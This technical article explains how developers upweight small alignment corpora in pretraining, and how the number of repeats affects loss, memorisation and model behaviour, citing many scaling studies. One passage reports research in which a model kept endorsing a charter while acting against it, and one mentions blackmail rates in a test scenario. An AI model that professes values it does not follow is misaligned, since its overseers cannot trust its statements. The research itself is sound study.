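# Repeating or expanding a small alignment corpus in language model pretraining

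## Why a higher share forces a small corpus to repeat

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage, its developer runs it over an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). After each batch, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller set of example conversations and graded answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

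The training budget, D, is the total number of tokens that a run processes, counting repeats. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained each of their research models on 500 billion tokens of web text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a far larger run of about 12.5 trillion tokens, and Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe one of about 27 trillion.

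Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code, mathematics and encyclopaedias. The data mixture sets each source's share, h, which is the fraction of all training tokens that come from it. Developers who want a model to learn more from one source raise its share, or "upweight" it. They can usually do this for web text by adding new pages, but a corpus of a few million tokens about how an AI should behave soon runs out. They can then fill the larger share from that corpus only by training on the same documents again.

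### What an alignment corpus contains

An alignment corpus is often built around a single governing document, which some companies call a constitution and others a model specification. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's Model Spec as an evolving document that covers both background values and explicit rules. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models runs to over 35,000 tokens. Even a document that long makes a very small corpus, since a 500-billion-token training run has room for about 14 million copies of it.

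So developers add other texts to the governing document, such as essays that explain its principles, articles that describe an AI acting on them, and stories in which an AI behaves well. Most of these are synthetic documents, which a language model writes to look like ordinary pretraining text. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used up to 41 million tokens of documents discussing a specification, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report an experiment with 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. Tice and colleagues used a much bigger corpus, with about 5 billion tokens for pretraining alone, in the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plot summaries. They also tried two collections of stories, one of about 346 million tokens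 and another of about 880 million tokens that inserts a kindly AI companion into public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*.

Developers give such text more than the small share of the budget it would naturally fill mainly because post-training can demonstrate good behaviour in only some of the situations a model will meet. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that elsewhere the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs act, and they suspect that much of this came from science fiction about badly behaved machines. Upweighting is an attempt to change what the model falls back on. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, also cite earlier work in which models learned a knowledge-dense source only once its share passed a critical threshold. Below the threshold, even further training could fail to teach it. That result concerns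 knowledge and may not carry over to behaviour, but it gives a developer some reason to doubt that a very small share will work.

### The identity r = hD/U

Let U be the number of unique tokens in the corpus, that is, its size before any repetition. A share h of a budget D reserves hD tokens for the corpus. If the corpus has only U tokens to offer, the run must go through it

$$r = \frac{hD}{U}$$

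times on average. In words: passes equal the share times the training budget, divided by the size of the corpus. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, write the same identity with different letters, as do Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*. Many authors call passes "epochs" or "repetitions". On this count r = 1 means that the run uses each token once and repeats nothing.

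The ratio U/D is the share that the corpus would have if the run used it exactly once. The number of passes equals the chosen share divided by this one-pass share, so a developer who wants ten times the one-pass share must repeat the corpus for ten passes, however the data is ordered.

The value r is only an average. If the training program samples documents at random with replacement, it draws some more often than others. At r = 1, it would miss about 37% of the documents and draw some of the others two or three times.

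A 1% share of a 500-billion-token run is 5 billion tokens. Filling that share takes about 357 passes over a 14-million-token corpus, about 122 passes over a 41-million-token corpus, or one pass over a 5-billion-token corpus.

The same calculation gives fewer repeats for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, observe that the term has no standard definition. They use it for training that mixes specialised text with general text and typically lasts longer than fine-tuning (further training on a narrow target dataset) but not as long as pretraining. Tice and colleagues midtrained on 50 billion tokens. One per cent of that is 500 million tokens, or about 36 passes through the 14-million-token corpus, 12 through the 41-million-token corpus, and a tenth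 of a pass through the largest.

| Corpus | Unique tokens (U) | Passes at 1% of 50 billion | Passes at 1% of 500 billion | Passes at 1% of 27 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution alone | 35,000 | 14,300 | 143,000 | 7.7 million |
| Stories, Kutasov and colleagues | 14 million | 36 | 357 | 19,300 |
| Specification documents, *Model Spec Midtraining* | 41 million | 12 | 122 | 6,600 |
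| Shorter stories, Tice and colleagues | 346 million | 1.4 | 14 | 780 |
| Rewritten novels, Tice and colleagues | 880 million | 0.6 | 5.7 | 307 |
| Synthetic documents, Tice and colleagues | 5 billion | 0.1 | 1 | 54 |

Most of these figures are hypothetical. The 14-million-token story corpus and the 41-million-token corpus each had a separate training stage after pretraining, so the stories were never repeated 357 times in a pretraining run. The 5-billion-token corpus was used in pretraining, but it was added to 500 billion other tokens, so its share was slightly under 1%.

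### The squeeze as budgets grow

At a fixed share, the number of passes rises in proportion to D, as the last column of the table shows. A corpus that needs one pass at 500 billion tokens needs 54 at 27 trillion. If the number of passes is fixed instead, the share falls as D grows, since h = rU/D. Ten passes over the 14-million-token corpus total 140 million tokens, which is 0.028% of a 500-billion-token run, 0.0011% of a 12.5-trillion-token run and 0.0005% of a 27-trillion-token run.

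Larger models tend to require more repetition for the same share, because developers tend to train them on more tokens. Developers usually compare training budgets in tokens per parameter. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues, 500 billion tokens is about 72 per parameter. A model ten times the size would need 5 trillion tokens to keep the same ratio, and a 1% share would then require about 3,570 passes over the 14-million-token corpus.

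Repetition also makes small trial runs misleading. Suppose a developer tests a 1% share with a sixteenth of the final training budget. The trial goes through the 14-million-token corpus about 22 times and the final run 357 times, so the trial may show no harm even when repetition will do a lot of harm in the final run. Zhou and colleagues call this a repetition mismatch. In their experiments, the best share for the scarce source fell as the budget grew.

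Published mixtures normally repeat their sources far fewer than 357 times. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run with no upweighting. Its pool holds about 450 billion tokens and its budget is 400 billion, so every source gets 0.89 of a pass and no document appears twice. A 14-million-token corpus in that pool would have had a share of about 0.003%. The mixture of Droste and colleagues is more typical of developers who favour some sources. Its code-bearing web pages, 427.9 billion tokens, fill 5.6% of a first-phase pool of about 23 trillion, so the identity gives three passes, as the paper reports. The better web text and the synthetic text mostly get one to three passes, and some specialised material gets four or five. The highest figure the paper singles out is 8.4 passes, for the best tenth of a collection of German web text, because good native German text is scarce. The run stopped after about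 20 of the 23 trillion tokens, so the real counts were a little lower.

### Loss, memorisation and disposition

Whether many passes help or hurt depends on what one measures. Researchers usually measure held-out loss, the model's prediction error on text of the same kind that they kept out of training. For a held-out text of M tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

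where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in light of the tokens before it. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in ten.

Early passes over a scarce source lower this number. After enough passes it can start to rise, even while the error on the training documents keeps falling. The rise marks the start of overfitting, where the model fits those particular documents at the expense of others like them. A related effect is memorisation, in which the model stores passages well enough to reproduce them. In late 2025, for example, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its values, and Willison recounts that Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed the text had been used in training. Recitation alone does not show how many passes produced it, or whether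 the memorisation harmed the model.

The developer of an alignment corpus wants to instil a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way, which only tests of behaviour can measure. A model could lower its loss on unseen essays about a constitution by learning their vocabulary and layout, yet behave no differently. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for dispatching ships, then fine-tuned it on dispatching decisions. When 2% of those decisions favoured profit over the charter, the model mostly stopped following the charter but still described and endorsed it about as often as before. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model may memorise a constitution without internalising it, although across their own models, better recall of the constitution was associated with less blackmail in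 a test scenario.

Held-out loss and the model's disposition can therefore change together or separately. An experiment that finds the number of passes with the lowest held-out loss shows how long a model keeps learning to predict that kind of text. The number that best instils a disposition could be lower or higher.

### The options

Every way out of the squeeze changes a term in r = hD/U.

The simplest option is to accept a smaller share. The developer picks a tolerable number of passes over the corpus and lets h fall to match. This displaces almost no other text, but as already mentioned, the corpus may then make up too little of the training data to teach the model anything.

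Alternatively, the developer can keep the share and repeat the corpus. As the German example shows, this is ordinary practice when the number of repetitions is modest. The model usually learns less from later passes than from the first, and researchers express the shortfall in effective tokens, the number of fresh tokens that would have helped as much as the repeated ones did. Results from runs that repeat all their data may not apply to an alignment corpus, which would normally be a small source within a much larger body of generic web text that does not repeat.

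A third option is to enlarge U by admitting more loosely related text. Sedova and colleagues tried this with web pages that a classifier had scored for quality. The top 1% contained 26 million tokens, and relaxing the threshold expanded the set to up to 982 million. After 30 billion training tokens, a model trained with pages from the top 10%, excluding the very best, reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for one that kept repeating the top 1%. For an alignment corpus, however, the nearest loosely related material is everything else people have written about AI. When Tice and colleagues removed most of that material from pretraining, their models chose misaligned actions less often, so broadening the corpus could add the kind of text it is meant to counteract.

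Generating new text also enlarges U, and developers keep control of the content. Baines and colleagues start from a short specification of a fact, rule or motivation and have a model write documents of many types, for many audiences, that convey it. But U counts tokens, so it grows even when the new text is a semantic duplicate, which says the same thing as another text in different words. Tice and colleagues built their corpus from 2,671 test questions, with an average of 2,815 documents on the aligned side of each. A run that uses that corpus once has r = 1 but still covers each scenario thousands of times. Experiments would have to show whether this works like varied text or like repetition.

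Finally, the developer can shrink D by moving the corpus to a shorter, later stage. The product hD determines the number of passes, so a short stage can combine a large share with little repetition. One pass over 14 million tokens fills half of a stage of 28 million. This works only if the stage is short. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes midtraining of 1.26 trillion tokens per model, where a 1% share would require 900 passes over the same corpus. Timing may also matter. In experiments with code, Liu and colleagues found that a high share of specialised text was workable when introduced early, but that the share had to be lower when the text was introduced late. Tice and colleagues, however, got most of the benefit of their alignment documents by adding them only in the last tenth of training.

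## Experiments that repeat the entire training set

Developers often quote a rule that a language model can go through its training data about four times with almost no loss in performance. The rule comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. Each training run repeated its whole dataset without adding fresh text.

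### The four-pass rule

For the main comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the model's size and the training budget and varied only how much of the text was unique. Their largest models, with 8.7 billion parameters, each processed 178 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. One made a single pass over 178 billion unique tokens, another made four passes over 44 billion, and others made more passes over fewer tokens. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, to minimize differences in content between runs. The four-pass model's final held-out loss was only 0.5% higher than the one-pass model's.

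Scores on 19 language tasks followed a similar pattern. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, models with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 20.9 after one pass, 20.6 after four and 19.2 after 14. At 44 passes the average fell to 14.1, and held-out loss in such runs started to rise midway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that repetition improves models meaningfully up to about 16 passes and very little after that.

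Repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for roughly four passes, and a model can keep learning from repeats for much longer. In a separate set of runs, the researchers fixed the unique data at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the number of passes and the size of the model. With 100 million unique tokens, a model of 146 million parameters reached its lowest loss at 59 passes. For several models, the loss went up at 200 passes and then came down again, a pattern called double descent.

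### The effective-data formula

To predict the loss of a repeated run, Muennighoff and colleagues estimated its effective tokens, D′. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a constant fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is δ, the first repeat is worth 1 − δ of a fresh token, the second (1 − δ)², and so on. A run of r passes makes R = r − 1 repeats, so

$$D' = U + U\sum_{k=1}^{R}(1-\delta)^k = U + U\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left[1-(1-\delta)^R\right].$$

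Now let R* = (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−δ), which is close to e^(−1/R*). Substituting gives the form that later papers use:

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right).$$

R* is a decay constant. After R repeats, one more is worth about e^(−R/R*) of a pass over fresh text. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave R* ≈ 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. By this formula, four passes over the same text are worth 3.73 passes over fresh text, and 16 are worth 10.6. The paper loosely calls R* a "half-life", but the value of another repeat falls to half that of a fresh pass after about 11 repeats, and to 37% after R* repeats.

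As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches (1 + R*)U. With R* at 15.4, repeating a corpus can make it worth at most 16.4 times its size in fresh text.

The last step is to put D′ into the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard formula for predicting loss from model size and data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D'^{\beta}}.$$

Here N is the number of parameters, E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other constants come from fits to training runs. The full version also discounts parameters in models that are too large for their data. Each extra pass increases D′, which shrinks the last term, so the predicted loss can flatten out but never rise, whatever the value of R*.

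Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this limitation. They left most of the runs with rising loss out of the fit, reasoning that a developer can avoid the problem by stopping sooner. They also tried a version that allowed the loss to rise, but it made the benefits of repetition fade far too slowly. Leaving out the upturn is reasonable for estimating the value of the first few passes, but it removes the part of the curve most useful to a developer deciding when to stop.

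### What makes repetition harmful

Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, tested much heavier repetition. They trained each model on about 34 billion tokens, using either unique text, 64 passes over 537 million tokens, or 256 passes over 134 million. The models were T5-type, which learn to fill in hidden stretches of text. In the base-sized model, 256 passes cut accuracy at this task from 64.6% to 61.7%. The model's score on a reading test after fine-tuning also fell, from 90.0 to 88.1.

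Dataset size mattered a great deal. Repeating 134 million tokens 256 times caused clear overfitting, but repeating 537 million tokens 256 times did not. Parameter count also mattered. The largest model, trained on 134 million tokens, did worse than a smaller one trained on 537 million, even though it used more computation.

Bigger models have more parameters and do more computation per token, so Xue and colleagues tested the two separately. Repetition degraded the model less when they halved the parameters at equal computation by making layers share them. When they doubled the parameters with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, repetition did more damage. Increasing the computation alone made no clear difference.

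Repeating Wikipedia lowered models' scores on the reading test about as much as repeating ordinary web pages did, even though Wikipedia is better text. So a developer should not assume that an alignment corpus can be repeated more times without harm just because it is carefully written.

The effect of repetition seems to depend on how predictable the text is. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small models separately on seven sources for up to 16 passes. By the end, loss on code had risen well above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen. Across the seven sources, loss rose more when the mix of words was more predictable. A synthetic alignment corpus full of stock phrases might behave more like code than like books, although none of these studies tested one.

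Chai and Xiong also found that the best number of passes falls as models get larger if the amount of unique data stays fixed. When they gave every model the same billion unique tokens, the number of passes with the lowest loss fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they increased the unique data in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 on web text.

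### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built the upturn into the formula. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. First they fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs. Then they used it to predict the repeated runs as though every token were fresh, and measured how far the real loss exceeded the prediction. The excess was larger for bigger models and for smaller datasets, so they added a term for it:

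$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(rU)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The third term counts repeated tokens at full value. The fourth is the overfitting penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. P is a constant fitted to the repeated runs.

With each pass the third term shrinks and the penalty grows. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the number of passes at which the loss is lowest:

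$$r_{\min} = \left(\frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{P N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

With the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted, a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens does best at about 8 passes, and a model with 1 billion parameters does best at about 3. Chai and Xiong's experiments provide a rough outside check. For 2 billion parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, the formula gives 3.7 passes and they measured 3.6. For 127 million parameters, it gives 26 and they measured 15, but 26 passes is well outside the range used for the fit.

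The penalty formula fit much better than the effective-data formula, explaining 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs compared with 58%. A version with three more constants, in which damage grows faster than the number of repeats, explained 99%. The penalty formulas also fit Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs better, explaining 94% to 96% of the variation compared with 84% to 87%.

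Two later papers support a separate penalty. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), removing the penalty increased the prediction error by 1.8 to 3.4 times, and the effective-data formula did no better than having no penalty. Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which the effective-data formula cannot produce.

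The choice of formula affects how large a model a developer should train and how many times to repeat the data. Lovelace and colleagues used each formula to find the best plan for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, then trained the models. The effective-data formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes, while their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. Their plan reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the effective-data plan.

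Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to favour smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the baseline. Muennighoff's team had fitted its Chinchilla constants to another group's runs, and those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass results. Refitting the constants raised this figure to 99% and reversed the advice. The four-pass result does not depend on the baseline, because it comes from comparing runs directly.

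### Regularisation and other kinds of model

These estimates also depend on regularisation, any technique that discourages overfitting. Xue and colleagues had most success with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It recovered 1.2 of the 2.9 points of accuracy lost to repetition, but lowered accuracy by about a point when data was plentiful.

Later work concentrated on weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even at the best number of passes for each. The best weight decay for the larger models was about 30 times the usual value. With weight decay tuned, loss fell steadily as models grew, and the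 best runs made 8 to 16 passes. Kim and colleagues estimated that if they also combined the predictions of several separately trained models, they could match the standard method with about a fifth of the data.

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant P by about 70%. The higher weight decay also raised the loss of single-pass runs, so it was worthwhile only with enough repetition. This makes it a poor fit for repeating an alignment corpus, because weight decay acts on the whole model and would raise the loss on all the text that does not repeat.

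Some of the largest claims about repetition concern diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated an R* of about 500 for these models and found that repeated text stayed almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 passes. With 100 million unique tokens, the paper's best diffusion model trained for 500 passes and its best next-token model for 50.

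Most of the advantage that earlier work found for diffusion models over ordinary ones is explained by its use of the standard weight decay for both. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the advantage at 257 million parameters, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. Strong weight decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two types were about equal. Hiding random tokens still helped a little. Training ordinary models on masked copies of the text as well as the originals gave a gain equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

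Sparse training has a smaller effect. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) held a fraction of the parameters at zero and kept changing which ones. With half the parameters at zero, R* rose from 4.4 to about 6.9. Unlike the mixture-of-experts design that did badly in Xue and colleagues' tests, this method spreads the updates over a changing set of parameters.

The fitted values of R* therefore vary widely. The last three columns of the table below show the result of the effective-data formula for each value, in multiples of U.

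| Models | R* | Worth of 4 passes | Worth of 16 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Wu and colleagues | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Half the parameters at zero, Wu and colleagues | 6.9 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Standard weight decay, Lovelace and colleagues | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Strong weight decay, Lovelace and colleagues | 14.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| Ordinary, Muennighoff and colleagues | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
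| Diffusion, Prabhudesai and colleagues | 500 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 501 |

Four passes are worth between 3.2 and 4.0 passes of fresh text in every row, so the rule holds up fairly well for the first few passes. The figure of 16 is much less reliable, because the estimates for 16 passes differ by a factor of three and the formula leaves out the harm that heavy repetition can do.

### Why the rule does not carry over directly

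When only the alignment corpus repeats and the rest of the text is fresh, it is not obvious what U should mean in these formulas. For example, if the 14-million-token story corpus makes up 1% of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, a 6.9-billion-parameter model sees it about 36 times. If U is the story corpus alone, the one-constant penalty formula adds about 11 to the loss at the first repeat, which is worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If U is all the unique text in the stage, the average number of passes is 1.01 and the penalty almost disappears. Neither result is a believable forecast for the stories, and the runs the formula is based on can't show how U should be defined here.

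Some evidence suggests that repetition does less harm when the repeated text is mixed with fresh text. Chai and Xiong trained small models partly on a repeated subset, seen up to 32 times, and partly on fresh text. Every such run did worse than one with entirely fresh text, but the extra loss was only about a quarter of what their results from repeating the whole corpus implied. Spacing may be part of the reason, since fresh text separates the repeats. In their whole-corpus runs, repeating each portion of the data many times in a row did far more damage than returning to it once per pass. However, the repeated and fresh text in the mixed runs were of the same kind, so the results show how repetition affected the model's general prediction, not how much it learned from a scarce and distinctive source.

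The four-pass rule also compares repeated text with the same amount of fresh text of the same kind. A developer who has used up an alignment corpus has no such text unless someone writes or generates more. Otherwise, the developer must choose between another pass over the corpus and more generic text. Another pass could be the better choice long after repetition has become clearly less useful than fresh alignment documents would be.

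## Experiments that repeat one scarce source among fresh text

In 2026 several teams compared making another pass over a scarce corpus with training on more generic text. They mixed a deliberately limited corpus into web text and measured held-out loss on the scarce source. One large study found that 15 to 20 passes worked best, but another found that 3 to 6 did.

### Twenty passes over a small corpus

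Sedova and colleagues at Apple did more than 2,000 training runs on models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the scarce source was German web text, cut to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and the generic text was English. They repeated the experiment with French, Swahili and mathematical web pages, and in some runs they mixed in two scarce sources at once, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The German, French and Swahili runs used about 100 training tokens per parameter. For most combinations of model and corpus size, the team tried around 20 shares of scarce text in the training mix.

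They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Keeping it constant let them treat every saved state of a long run as the result of a shorter one, so they could measure the loss after 5 passes, 10 passes and so on from a single run.

Loss on German text fell at first and then, at high shares, rose sharply. The rise began at about the same number of passes whether the share was large or the corpus was small. The best number of passes grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. For the 50-million-token corpus, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. At 100 tokens per parameter, these shares come to almost the same number of passes:

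$$\frac{0.095\times 10.1\text{ billion}}{50\text{ million}}\approx 19, \qquad \frac{0.019\times 53.9\text{ billion}}{50\text{ million}}\approx 20.$$

The second figure could be too low, because the runs with the larger model covered only up to about 20 passes over this corpus.

Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss. With 100 million German tokens at a 20% share, the loss of the larger models eventually rose, while that of the smallest ones levelled off or kept falling. So larger models have a narrower range of safe shares. But when each model used its best share, larger models had a lower loss at every training budget.

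Repetition did not make up for the missing text. With about 60 billion German tokens, enough to avoid any repeats, a higher share of German always lowered the loss, and the advantage over the limited corpora grew during training. The gap also appeared on seven German-language benchmarks of science, common sense and reading. The largest model tested on them averaged 38.8% with 50 million unique tokens and 42.6% with 1 billion, each at its best share of German.

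The highest pass counts came from the runs with two scarce sources, in which models of 101 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. With 20 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 million of scientific papers, the best number of passes was about 30. With 25 times as much of each source, it stayed below 7. That low figure is partly due to a limit on the search, because the team tried mixtures in which the two sources together made up at most 60% of the training tokens, or six passes over the enlarged sources.

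These runs also show how to divide a share between two small corpora, such as stories and documents about a specification. When both were very small, dividing it in proportion to their sizes, so that each got the same number of passes, gave a lower average loss than dividing it equally, but equal shares did better when both were larger. The pass count did not have to be exact, especially for the smallest corpora, where a wide range of counts came close to the best loss.

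Sedova and colleagues compare their 15 to 20 passes with the four-pass rule and conclude that fresh text makes a model much more tolerant of repetition. But the four-pass rule describes how long repeated text works about as well as fresh text, while 15 to 20 is the number of passes that gives the lowest loss. A closer comparison is with the lowest-loss counts from whole-corpus experiments, which range from about 3 to 59 depending on the model, the corpus and the training settings. Chai and Xiong's mixed runs are better evidence that fresh text helps, because repetition did only about a quarter of the expected damage in them.

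### Repeating the best text or accepting weaker text

Sedova and colleagues reached a lower loss after 30 billion tokens with a looser quality filter (2.33) than by repeating the top 1% of pages (2.80). They measured loss on the quality classifier's training text, so a low loss meant the model was good at predicting the kind of page the classifier favoured.

The best filter changed during training. The narrower band, from the 95th to the 99th percentile, performed better until about 5 billion tokens, after which the model had repeated it so often that the wider band, from the 90th to the 99th, performed better.

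The gap between 2.33 and 2.80 is weaker evidence for a looser filter than it looks, because the smallest share the team tried was 10%. At 30 billion training tokens, that means about 115 passes over the 26 million tokens in the top 1%. Twenty passes would have needed a share of about 1.7%. The experiment therefore shows that lower-quality text beats extreme repetition of the best text, but not that it beats moderate repetition.

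When the team made every band five times larger, the wider band outperformed the narrower one only after about 14 billion tokens. With bands ten times larger, the narrower band did better throughout. When the team cut all the bands to the same size, so that each was repeated equally often, stricter filtering always gave a lower loss. A developer with a few million excellent alignment documents and many more of lower but still good quality should therefore expect the lower-quality ones to become more useful as the training budget grows, provided that they do not teach the wrong behaviour.

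### Three to six passes over larger corpora

Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, studied code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, one at a time. They trained every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, more than 100. One copy of the corpus made up 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training budget, and the model went through it one to seven times. Web text that did not repeat filled the rest, so each additional pass replaced an equal amount of web text.

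The best number of passes was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. To find out what these numbers depended on, the team fitted a parabola to the loss in each setting and took its lowest point as the best count. The correlations with the best count were:

| Property of the setting | Correlation with the best number of passes |
|---|---|
| Lowest held-out loss reached on the domain | −0.944 |
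| Model size | 0.400 |
| Unique text as a fraction of the budget | 0.018 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that the best number of passes fell in a perfectly straight line as the loss rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. So the best number of passes depended most on the kind of text, was slightly higher for larger models, and barely changed with the size of the corpus relative to the budget within the range tested.

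The first correlation suggests that predictable text can be repeated more often, but it comes from only four domains, and other evidence suggests the opposite. In Chai and Xiong's whole-corpus runs, repetition did more damage to sources with a more predictable mix of words. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found a similar pattern when they mixed 100 million scarce tokens with web text. For a model with 80 million parameters, the best repetition count they tested was 8 for formal mathematics and code, where the loss was only 0.76, and 24 for text derived from Wikipedia, where it was 2.91. A synthetic alignment corpus with a repetitive style might therefore tolerate more or fewer passes than ordinary prose, and a developer could not tell which from its loss alone.

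Li and colleagues also asked how well repeated text replaces fresh text of the same kind. They fixed the domain's share of the budget and compared one pass over a large corpus with several passes over a smaller one. With mathematics, going from one pass to four raised the loss only slightly. With Wikipedia, two passes did little harm, but more than two clearly raised the loss. Code and medical text behaved more like Wikipedia than like mathematics.

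The Wikipedia results are consistent despite their different numbers. Beyond two passes, repeated articles were much worse than new articles would have been, but three or four passes were still best when the alternative was generic web text.

### The effect of the learning rate

The number of passes a model can make before its loss rises also depends on when the learning rate starts to fall. Li and colleagues compared a constant rate with schedules that began to lower it at the start of training or after 25%, 50% or 75% of the run. The earlier the decline began, the fewer passes the model could make, and a constant rate allowed the most. They suggest that a model fits individual documents more closely when the learning rate is low, while the noisier updates at a high rate make this harder.

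Wang and Kanamori trained a separate model to completion for each pass count, lowering the learning rate gradually over the whole run. With 50 million parameters and a corpus of formal mathematics and code, 16 passes gave a slightly lower final loss than 8. But after 8 passes, the model scheduled for 16 already had a loss 0.034 lower than the model scheduled for 8, while its learning rate was still higher. Its remaining 8 passes raised its loss by 0.027. The longer run finished with a lower loss because of its schedule, even though the extra passes made its predictions of the scarce text worse.

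Both large studies used a constant learning rate for their main runs, so the schedule cannot explain why one found 15 to 20 passes and the other 3 to 6. But both figures may be too high for a developer who lowers the rate during training, as is usual. Tice and colleagues found it enough to add their documents only in the last tenth of training. If the learning rate is already low by then, a small corpus might overfit after fewer passes than it would earlier. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues varied the schedule but not when the repeated text appeared.

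### Why the best numbers differ

The table compares the designs. The unique fraction is the ratio U/D, the share that a single pass would fill.

| Experiment | Unique fraction | Tokens per parameter | Best share | Best passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues, German, 101 million parameters | 0.5% | 100 | 9.5% | 19 |
| Sedova and colleagues, German, 539 million parameters | 0.1% | 100 | 1.9% | 20 (about the most tested) |
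| Sedova and colleagues, Wikipedia and papers, 120 million tokens | 0.4% | 300 | 12% | 30 |
| Sedova and colleagues, Wikipedia and papers, 600 million tokens | 6% | 100 | 36% | 6 |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics | 2.5–10% | over 100 | 13–60% | 5–6 |
| Li and colleagues, Wikipedia | 2.5–10% | over 100 | 8–40% | 3–4 |
| Wang and Kanamori, PubMed, 35 million parameters | 1.7% | 174 | 80% (fixed) | 48 (the most tested) |
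| Wang and Kanamori, PubMed, 520 million parameters | 10% | 2 | 80% (fixed) | 8 |

#### The number of passes

The size of the scarce corpus relative to the training budget probably explains part of the gap between the two large studies, although neither team tested this directly. Each extra pass displaces as many generic tokens as the corpus contains, which may be 10% of the budget or only 0.1%. Generic text also helps a model predict the scarce source, so a pass that displaces less of it is easier to justify.

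The best support comes from Apple's own experiments. In the fourth row of the table, Sedova and colleagues used a medium-sized collection and a budget of 10 billion tokens. The unique fraction was 6%, and about 6 passes worked best, although the 60% limit on shares would have allowed up to 10. Li and colleagues found a similar count at similar fractions.

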